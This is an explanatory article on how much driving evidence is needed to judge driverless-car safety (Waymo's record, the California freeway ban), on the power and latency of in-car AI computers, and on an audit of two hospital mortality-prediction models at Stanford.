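Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In a mailing-list exchange, the software engineer Derek Jones called that figure "just silly" because a fleet can have more than 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone can know before allowing a car into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already in mass use, so if the cars turn out to be dangerous, people will have died while the evidence was being collected.

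### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem earlier, because some equipment on civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They noted that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

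Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how much a period of safe operation should raise an engineer's confidence. For a commercial aircraft, the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence the engineer already had.

The standard for cars is easier to test. At 25 miles per hour, one death per 92 million miles is one per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times as frequent as one per billion hours. A large fleet can gather that much experience within a few years, but only by carrying passengers.

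### Waymo's record

By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

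Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, and counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them.

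Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company knows only the mileage of its own cars, so it has to compare their crash rate with the one-in-100 figure. Using one in 200 would make a driverless car look about twice as dangerous as it is.

These are the counts that Waymo's figures imply. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count and treat the human figure as exact:

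| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain reductions of this size, but a biased comparison could explain part of them. Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much. The reduction in serious injuries is less certain, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and marks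 a case "unknown" when it can't get the report in time.

The comparison group is more open to debate. It includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone, but insurers do know the age of a car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that study. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, classified the crashes themselves and counted 64 serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports an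 advantage over human drivers.

The reduction also varies by city. It is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, although Waymo's injury rates in the two cities are close (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles). Most of the difference comes from the human drivers' rates, which are 6.71 and 2.49, so a percentage from one city is a poor forecast for another.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. The distance is just short of the 275 million miles that Waymo would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven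 far enough to compare deaths separately.

### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that p never changes, but Waymo keeps changing the software. A new release might drive better than the old one or contain a new fault, so strictly speaking its record starts at zero miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each.

Suppose one release covers 20 million miles before the next replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 13, so it would soon be clear if a release was no better than a human driver. Having no serious injuries would be just enough to show an improvement over human drivers. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, or 14 times the human rate. More frequent updates would leave a company with less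 evidence about serious injuries and deaths for the version on the road.

Some of the evidence from before an update should still count, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. Software engineers have tried to calculate how much of it counts with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failure rates observed as developers remove one bug after another. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In one, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so 23 repairs would have met the aircraft standard. But finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years of testing, and for the other programs the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

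These models also assume that repairs keep helping at the same pace, but a small change to a learned system can have large effects. Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. After many updates, the reduction is about the same. The two results are nearly independent, because those early miles make up less than 3 percent of the present total. This makes it less likely that updates often do serious damage, but a future update still could. Larger changes are also coming. By July 2026, Waymo had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

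### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. Safety problems had already stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California once that year. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it had been offering them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

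The 82 percent reduction didn't reveal this, partly because the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a useful result. Waymo also said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026), so a count of injury crashes wouldn't have included them.

Even a complete count of crashes can hide a serious weakness that appears only in rare situations. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction zone, and the car were 100 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere, this would add about two injury crashes to the 183 over 271 million miles. The overall reduction would still be 82 percent. Human drivers' weaknesses differ from person to person, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a fault in handling traffic cones may affect all of them on the same day.

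### Ways to manage with fewer miles

Counting less severe events, which happen more often, reduces the number of miles needed. In Kalra and Paddock's table, demonstrating a 20 percent improvement takes 11 billion miles for deaths but 161 million for injuries. But minor crashes predict deaths only if the ratio between them is known, and a driverless car may not share the human ratio. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars don't. Human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo had 61. The mix of crashes also differs, with rear-end collisions making up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and almost half of Waymo's. So far, the difference in severity favours Waymo's cars, but another company's cars might have few minor crashes and an unusual number of fatal ones.

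Events without a crash can still be useful warnings. The DMV acted without waiting for a car to hit a construction worker. An incursion into a work zone shows that something is wrong, even if nobody can convert it into a number of deaths.

Test miles can accumulate much faster in simulation than on roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of replaying scripted scenes, so it can reveal dangers nobody had thought of. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every vehicle and traffic light, so the runs tested its decisions but not its perception. Such a test can expose bad software in relatively few miles, but confirming that software is good takes many more simulated miles and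 a simulator whose rare events resemble real ones.

Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they concern crashes that humans had, and a driverless car may have different ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier work and found that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether the test equipment could be trusted and whether it correctly identified failures.

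A company can also limit the harm by releasing its cars in stages. Waymo starts in a new city with its employees as passengers, then opens the service to the public, and it tests driverless cars on freeways before offering freeway rides. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate is 3/n per mile by the rule of three. Over another n miles, that implies an average of no more than three deaths, provided that the cars and roads stay the same. A company that drove 100n miles in the next stage instead could be risking 300 deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, along with rules that regulators review and revise as evidence arrives.

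The restriction in California fits this approach because it took away one stage. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. It also shows a weakness of the approach, since the cars had passed through Waymo's stages before the faults were discovered. Staged release accepts some risk to today's road users for the sake of later ones, and Strigini treats this as an ethical question that statistics can't answer.

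The remaining option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which many industries already require. Waymo prepares one and checks each new release against set criteria before using it. A new version has no miles of its own, so this is the only substantial evidence available for it. Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to such an argument than to consider the miles alone.

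For example, suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After 20 million miles without a death, an engineer who initially thought the two equally likely should be 71 percent confident that the car is good, and one who was already 90 percent confident should be 96 percent confident. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the safety case justified the initial 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have collected little evidence on how well their recommended practices work, or on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

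### Whether tests can predict performance

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues against approving AI systems by testing them, because a test predicts future performance only if a causal theory links the two. When a car protects its passengers in a crash at 35 miles per hour, engineers can infer from the physics of collisions that it will also protect them at 20, because the forces will be smaller. No such theory covers deep learning. A network may pass a test by using a coincidence in the test data, so passing even a large test is little evidence that it will handle the next case correctly. The paper concludes that a human should approve every high-risk decision.

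The objection is strong against a fixed set of test scenes but weaker against a driving record. In a simulation, a car might stop for every pedestrian because of some detail in how the simulator draws people, and the tester would have no theory to show that real pedestrians lack that detail. Insurers predict next year's claims without a theory of how each driver thinks, because next year's roads and drivers will be much like this year's. Waymo's record supports the same kind of prediction for the same streets, software and weather. Having a person approve each decision isn't practical for a car that must brake within a second, and human drivers have a worse record than Waymo's cars.

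The sampling argument no longer applies once conditions change. An engineer who wants to apply the record from city streets to freeways, or from one release to the next, needs something like a causal theory of which parts of the system the change affects and how. The areas in Waymo's analysis get no appreciable snow, so 271 million miles there provide very little evidence about winter driving in Denver, where the company was preparing in July 2026 to start driverless operations.

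## The power and energy used by a driverless car's computer

The size of a driverless car's AI models can affect how quickly the car reacts and how much electricity it uses, though regulators need the same number of miles to judge the car whether its software has a million parameters or ten billion. The car can't wait for a distant data centre to respond, so it carries its own computer, which has to finish its work on time using power from the car's battery.

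### From camera to brake

In InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?*, Kay Stepper of the carmaker Lucid explains that a typical camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with 5 to 8 million pixels. Fourteen such cameras produce between 2 and 3.4 billion pixels a second. Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, add more data. Neural networks turn these data into a description of the road and the people on it. Other software predicts how those people will move and chooses a path, and the car steers or brakes accordingly.

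Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with custom chips that perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, mostly to process data from 13 cameras, lidar and radar. The computer has two halves, which normally share the work. If one fails, the other takes over, so each half needs enough capacity to keep the car safe without the other.

The car keeps moving while the computer works. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, give the stopping distance as

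d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a the strongest possible deceleration and L the delay between sensing and acting. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking takes 64 metres, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 3 metres. According to *COLA* (2023), a study of delay in driverless cars, human drivers typically take 700 to 1,500 milliseconds to react, which adds 21 to 45 metres at this speed. Engineers expect a driverless car to take less than 150.

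Weng and Yun added delays to a network that drove a simulated car through two towns. With up to 100 milliseconds of delay, it completed at least 92 percent of its routes. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8 percent and collided on at least 83 percent. The threshold probably applies only to this network, since people drive safely with much longer delays by anticipating what will happen. Each configuration had only 12 runs, and the network updated its commands less often in the slower tests.

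Smaller images reduce the delay but make small objects harder to detect. When Weng and Yun shrank the images to three quarters of their width and height, the car ran more red lights. Using full-size images only near traffic lights cut the violations from 42 to 15 without raising the maximum delay. Their program had the lights' locations, which a real car would have to get from a map.

### The slowest result in a thousand

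Suppose a network usually takes 50 milliseconds to run but takes a second once in every thousand runs. Its average is only 51 milliseconds, but at 30 runs a second a slow run happens about every 33 seconds, and each time a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres using old information.

*COLA* identifies rare long delays as the key factor in safety. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that a car's software modules ranked differently by maximum delay than by average delay. The module that maps the occupied space around the car had a low average delay but a high maximum. Delays can also compound. Once lidar processing took more than 100 milliseconds, the response time of the whole system rose much faster.

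*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark, scores driving computers by the delay that 99.9 percent of results stay within. Shojaei and colleagues chose that level partly because a test run then takes about a day, while a stricter level could take weeks, since rarer delays, like road deaths, take longer to measure. But a computer could meet this standard and still exceed the delay limit every 33 seconds, which is far too often for a braking system.

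Engineers could calculate an absolute worst case instead, but it tends to be so pessimistic that the car would need far more hardware than necessary. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a compromise in which engineers limit the probability of a late result to match the failure rate that the safety goal tolerates. At 30 results a second, one late result per million hours means that each result has a probability of about one in 108 billion of being late. The car should also detect a likely delay while the computation is running, so that it can switch to a safe fallback in time.

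### One billion cars

In Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, three MIT researchers estimated what would happen if most of the world's cars carried such computers. Their model multiplies four quantities:

emissions = cars × computer power × hours driven × carbon intensity of electricity

In their best-known scenario, a billion cars drive for an hour a day with computers that draw 840 watts. The electricity they use in a year is

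1 billion × 0.84 kilowatts × 365 hours = 307 billion kilowatt-hours

or 307 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 840 watts isn't a measurement. It is the power at which the cars' emissions would equal the 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that the study attributes to data centres in 2018.

This is a match in emissions only, though InsideEVs and others have reported it as a match in energy. The study puts the data centres' electricity use at 205 TWh, a third less than the cars' 307 TWh. A billion cars would use as much electricity as the data centres if each car's computer drew about 560 watts.

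Because the model multiplies its inputs, an error of 10 percent in any of them changes the result by 10 percent. At 2.5 kilowatts per car, 335 million cars would match the data centres' emissions. Sudhakar and colleagues also ran a million simulations with uncertain inputs, in which about 95 percent of 1.2 billion vehicles were driverless. In 90 percent of these scenarios, the break-even power, at which the fleet's emissions equal the data centres', was below 1.2 kilowatts per car. That makes 1.2 kilowatts a poor target, because the fleet would exceed the data centres' emissions in most scenarios. With the study's average inputs, the break-even power is about 0.9 kilowatts.

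The computer's power was the hardest input to estimate because companies keep their software secret. The MIT team measured one network on a graphics processor and scaled the result to Nvidia's Orin, a chip for cars. With eight cameras, ten tasks and 60 runs a second, average emissions were about twice those of data centres. Adding cameras and tasks raised emissions much further. The team's model leaves out the sensors, the manufacture of the computers and the training of the networks.

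The study's most demanding conclusion is that hardware efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions from driverless cars' computers in 2050 at the level of data centres in 2018. This assumes that nearly all cars are driverless by then, computing workloads double every three years and electricity gets cleaner at its 2019 rate. The researchers estimated from ten chips that efficiency was doubling every 2.8 years. Even at that rate, efficiency would keep pace with the workload and power per car would stay roughly level. Halving that power by 2050 would take only about one extra doubling. The 1.1-year target therefore probably assumes a much heavier starting workload than today's robotaxis run.

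### The power used in 2025 and 2026

Published figures for newer cars are mostly estimates, company targets or design limits. InsideEVs quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who estimates that Waymo's Jaguar cars use about 1 kilowatt for self-driving and that its newer models may use about the same. Cruise's earlier cars used 1.5 to 3 kilowatts. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (Peltonen, 2026) collects secondhand estimates for Tesla's current computers, which run software that a driver supervises. *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) gives an estimate for their successor. NVIDIA rates the development kit for its Thor car computer at 350 watts. The last column of the table below repeats the MIT calculation for a billion cars, each driving an hour a day.

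| System | Power | Basis | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla HW3 and HW4, normal driving | 70–150 W | secondhand estimates in Peltonen | 26–55 TWh |
| Thor development kit | 350 W | NVIDIA's design limit | 128 TWh |
| Industry target for self-driving | 500 W | Stepper, in InsideEVs | 183 TWh |
| Tesla AI5, heavy load | up to 800 W | estimate in Alvarez | 292 TWh |
| Waymo's Jaguar cars | about 1,000 W | analyst's estimate in InsideEVs | 365 TWh |
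| Rivian's planned robotaxis | 1,100 W | company target in InsideEVs | 402 TWh |

The table's figures cover different things, so they can't show which company is most efficient. A chip uses less power than the computer around it. For example, a Thor module for robots draws 40 to 130 watts, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. Sensors can use more power than the computer. Peltonen measured a small laboratory set-up at 108 watts, of which the computer took 35 and the lidar and cameras took most of the rest. That computer was only reading and saving data, without running any neural networks.

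The computers in today's driverless fleets use very little electricity in total. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*. If each vehicle's computer used 1 kilowatt for 20 hours a day, together they would consume about 0.03 TWh a year.

A driverless car's computer adds a larger percentage to the car's energy consumption at low speeds. Peltonen estimates that 1 kilowatt of computing adds about 5 percent to an electric car's consumption. This is roughly right at 100 kilometres an hour, but at 40 the same trip takes two and a half times as long, so the computer adds 13 to 17 percent. The percentage is higher still in an efficient car. *Tesla Cybercab certified as the most efficient EV ever built* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxi consumes 165 watt-hours per mile. At 25 miles an hour, a 1-kilowatt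 computer would use 40 watt-hours per mile, almost a quarter of that.

Cars can save some of this energy by computing less when the road is simple. In tests reported in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025), adjusting the perception software to the situation cut its energy use by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5 and extended the driving range by 3.9 to 8.5 percent.

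### Cars and data centres

The MIT comparison used 2018 figures for data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. A billion cars with 1-kilowatt computers would use somewhat less than data centres did in 2024, and well under half of the 2030 projection. The agency's totals cover all data centres, including those that store films or process payments.

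Energy per query is a narrower measure. Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. The figure includes processors, memory, idle spare machines and cooling. Counting only the AI chips while they were working would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google's figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. The median is also a poor guide to long tasks, which can use many times more energy.

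A driverless car's computer drawing 1 kilowatt uses as much electricity in an hour as about 4,000 Gemini prompts, mainly because it runs its neural networks so often. In an example from the MIT study, a car that applies ten networks to images from each of ten cameras 60 times a second runs a network 21.6 million times an hour. At 1 kilowatt, each run would use about 0.00005 watt-hours, roughly a five-thousandth of the energy used by a Gemini prompt.

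### Whether complexity raises the cost

On the same hardware and with the same input, a larger model usually takes longer to run. Shojaei and colleagues tested two networks on six camera images of equal size. BEVFormer-tiny, which has 45 million parameters and detects objects, took 100 milliseconds. UniAD, which has 85 million parameters and also predicts movements and plans a path, took 614 milliseconds.

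The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to computing time, though. SSD, an object detector with only 14 million parameters, took 592 milliseconds on the same graphics processor because it processed one image with 8.3 million pixels, almost four times as many as the six smaller images combined. Detectors like SSD apply the same parameters many times across an image, so the rule of two operations per parameter doesn't hold for them.

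The computing needed for a given ability has also fallen quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 1,000 units of computing to train would take fewer than 5 units three years later. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Both sources concern general AI models, mainly their training, so they don't show how fast the cost of running a driving model is falling.

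Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *FlashDrive*, which speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model with 10 billion parameters that writes a short piece of reasoning before choosing a path. The model originally took 717 milliseconds per run. Each run covered four frames from every camera, three of which the model had already processed, so they stored and reused those results. A small network drafted several words of the reasoning at once for the large model to check. They also skipped half of the steps that refine the path and made the program more efficient. Together with 4-bit parameters, these changes cut the time to 151 milliseconds. After the changes, the best of six predicted paths was on average only about 8 centimetres further from the path the car had actually taken.

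Li and colleagues used a workstation's graphics processor, and computers in cars are slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports that two other driving models took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per run on an Orin computer. A similar shortcut reduced these times to 0.9 and 3.7 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 27 metres in 0.9 seconds. Large models can still be useful if faster software handles braking. According to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Waymo uses its vision-language model for tasks that tolerate more delay.

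Total energy use rises when the amount of computing grows faster than the energy per operation falls. InsideEVs reports that Rivian's new car computer has four times the computing power of its predecessor and uses 50 percent more electricity. Each operation may therefore need over 60 percent less energy, even though the computer uses more in total. Sudhakar and colleagues expect safety concerns to encourage engineers to use efficiency gains for more computing. If engineers halve the time a network needs, they may decide to run it twice as often.

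### Smaller copies and new errors

Developers can also compress a finished model. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if the values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Pruning removes connections that contribute little, and developers usually train the network further afterwards. Han and co-authors (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned VGG-16 from 138 million parameters to about 10 million without losing accuracy. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, much as the ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a lookup table. DistilBERT, which Sanh and co-authors introduced in 2019, is 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster than the language model it imitates, and keeps 97 percent of that model's performance on language tests.

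Quantisation helps most when memory speed limits the computer. A language model has to read nearly all its parameters to write one token. Ten billion parameters at 16 bits take up 20 gigabytes, and Thor's memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second, so each token needs at least 73 milliseconds. Alpamayo's reasoning is about 16 tokens long, which would take 1.2 seconds at 16 bits and 0.3 seconds at 4 bits.

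Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits may save memory but no time when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested such quantised models for controlling robots in *LoopQ*. Quantisation cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but every quantised version was slower than the original on an Nvidia H100, and every 4-bit version was slower on a Thor computer. In one of the models, the part that generates movements has 13 percent of the parameters but takes 63 percent of the processor's time, and none of the methods tested on that model compressed that part. Even if the compressed layers had taken no time, the model would have been only 9 percent faster.

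Quantisation can also introduce errors that ordinary tests miss. Several compressed models did as well as the originals on the usual benchmark, but their success rates fell by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points when Bukhari and colleagues changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle or the position of objects. The error in individual movements did not help predict failures, and it varied twentyfold between some methods that succeeded equally often.

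A single camera frame made one quantised model produce a number too large for its 16-bit format, which crashed the program. In one set of 500 trials, only 432 ran. The model succeeded in 97.7 percent of those, so its performance in them did not reveal the fault.

A compressed model is a new network, so a proof about the original doesn't cover it, and its developers need to repeat the validation. Shojaei and colleagues require compressed driving models in their benchmark to keep at least 99 or 99.9 percent of the original's accuracy, depending on the model. This minimum is sensible for comparing computers but too coarse for safety. If the original recognises 900 of 1,000 road users, a compressed model that keeps 99 percent of its accuracy could miss nine more, and all nine could be cyclists at night. Developers also need to run the new tests on the computer that will be in the car. When Bukhari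 and colleagues ran identical files on three kinds of processor, between 1 and 10 percent of the trials ended differently.

### A common cause for cost and opacity

Seet and colleagues argue that dense interconnection makes neural networks both computationally demanding and opaque. Each connection has its own parameter, which the computer must store and adjust during training. The connections also let inputs affect the output in combination, which makes their individual effects hard to separate. With 40 inputs, there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three. They propose hardware whose parts exchange less information but each perform a more complicated computation. If such hardware also used less energy, companies would have a financial reason to adopt more interpretable models.

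The argument is plausible, but Seet and colleagues reason by analogy with additive models and decision trees and report no experiment of their own. The best evidence they cite comes from small networks that became more modular and easier to interpret when trained with a penalty on connections, and performed only slightly worse.

The amount of computing a model needs and how hard it is to understand also often change separately. Li and colleagues made a driving model almost five times faster without making it any easier to understand. Pruning removed more than 90 percent of VGG-16's connections, but nobody can interpret the 10 million that remain. Networks that process camera images often connect each unit to only a small patch of the image, but they still need a lot of computing because they repeat the calculation at so many positions. A vote among many small decision trees needs little computing,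 yet its decisions can be very hard to explain.

Seet and colleagues acknowledge that the brain is difficult to interpret even though its connections are more localised. They attribute this to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. They favour machines that compute with moving molecules, which nobody can build yet. For now, carmakers can reduce energy use with better chips and algorithms, but these probably won't make their models more interpretable.

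## An audit of two predictive models at one hospital

Many hospital models need far less computing than a driverless car. A model that adds up 46 weighted inputs takes about a hundred arithmetic operations per patient, so checking it mainly takes staff time. For *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022), Lu, Sattler and colleagues audited two models at Stanford Health Care in California and recorded how long each task took.

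Both models estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. The hospital wanted to use them to prompt advance care planning, which means talking with seriously ill patients about the care they want. In a survey of Californians, 70 percent said they would prefer to die at home, but only 30 percent of deaths in 2009 happened at home. A wrong prediction doesn't injure anyone directly, but a patient the model misses may receive treatment they would have refused.

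### Models, patients and labels

The first model, the End-of-Life Index, comes from Epic, the company that supplies Stanford's patient record software. It is a logistic regression, which adds up 46 weighted inputs, such as age, laboratory results and medications, and converts the total into a probability. Stanford's own model is an ensemble of decision trees with 13,189 inputs, including the tests and procedures that doctors ordered in the past year. It runs only on inpatients, so the auditors tested it in general hospital medicine and on the cancer wards. They tested the Epic model in both settings and in primary care.

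The auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, because waiting to see which patients died would have taken a year or more. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. The question takes a minute or two to answer, but it is a rough substitute for the outcome. In 16 earlier studies, clinicians' answers identified between 12 and 93 percent of the patients who died within a year.

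In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians replied and supplied 338 usable labels. In hospital medicine, 18 of 22 replied and supplied 409. On the cancer wards, two doctors from the audit team supplied 202 labels for patients they treated while on duty. The auditors then had to match each label with a prediction and a demographic record. In the two hospital settings, they lost about a quarter of the labels for the Epic model and 44 to 45 percent for Stanford's. Some patients appear more than once in the hospital data because of long or repeated stays.

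### Results for each setting

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it did not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that clinicians had labelled positive. The last column shows the number of positive labels divided by the number of deaths the model predicted.

| Setting and model | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Labels ÷ predicted deaths |
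|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 98% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 91% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 57% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 95% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 87% | 80% | 1.5 |

On the cancer wards, the Epic model flagged 32 cases, 28 of which clinicians had labelled positive. It missed the other 77 of the 105 cases that clinicians had labelled positive.

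Stanford's model found far more of these patients, partly because it flags anyone with a risk above 25 percent, while the auditors set Epic's threshold at 45 percent in the hospital. Lowering Epic's threshold would raise its sensitivity but produce more false alarms. A fairer comparison uses the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This was 85 percent for Stanford's model and 70 percent for Epic's on the cancer wards, and 86 and 78 percent in hospital medicine. Lu and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. Clinicians could also see the Stanford model's flag when they answered, and one of the two cancer doctors occasionally consulted it.

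Even a perfect model could score well above 1 in the last column, so these ratios don't establish that both models underestimate risk. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30 percent chance of dying within a year, and their doctor wouldn't be surprised by any of the deaths. The doctor gives 100 positive labels and a perfect model predicts 30 deaths, so the ratio is 3.3. In primary care, the clinicians were also looking two years ahead, while the model looked only one year ahead.

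### Thirteen missed cases

The auditors repeated the measurements for each sex, each decade of age, each recorded combination of race and ethnicity, and each of those combinations split by sex. They found no difference in performance between men and women overall. On the cancer wards, the Epic model flagged none of the 13 positive cases among Hispanic or Latino men whose records list their race as "Other" and 2 of the 9 among women in the same category. Results split only by sex or only by race would not have shown this difference.

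If the model's true sensitivity for these men were 27 percent, as for the ward as a whole, the model would miss all 13 cases about 2 percent of the time. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because chance can easily produce one result this unusual among dozens of subgroups. The 13 cases may also come from fewer than 13 men.

Lu and colleagues report lower sensitivity for this group in both models, but the evidence against Stanford's model is very weak. It missed the only two positive cases in hospital medicine, and its sensitivity for the group was not lower on the cancer wards. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0 to 25 percent for 0 out of 13, and 0 to 84 percent for 0 out of 2. The published intervals run from 0 to 0 in both cases because the auditors calculated them by resampling data that contained only zeros. They recommend exact methods for small groups.

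Without real outcomes, nobody can say whether the Epic model underestimated these men's risk or the clinicians overestimated it. The auditors think the model is more likely to be wrong, because clinicians on the cancer wards gave positive labels to this group about as often as to others. They also warn that the race and ethnicity in hospital records often differ from what patients report.

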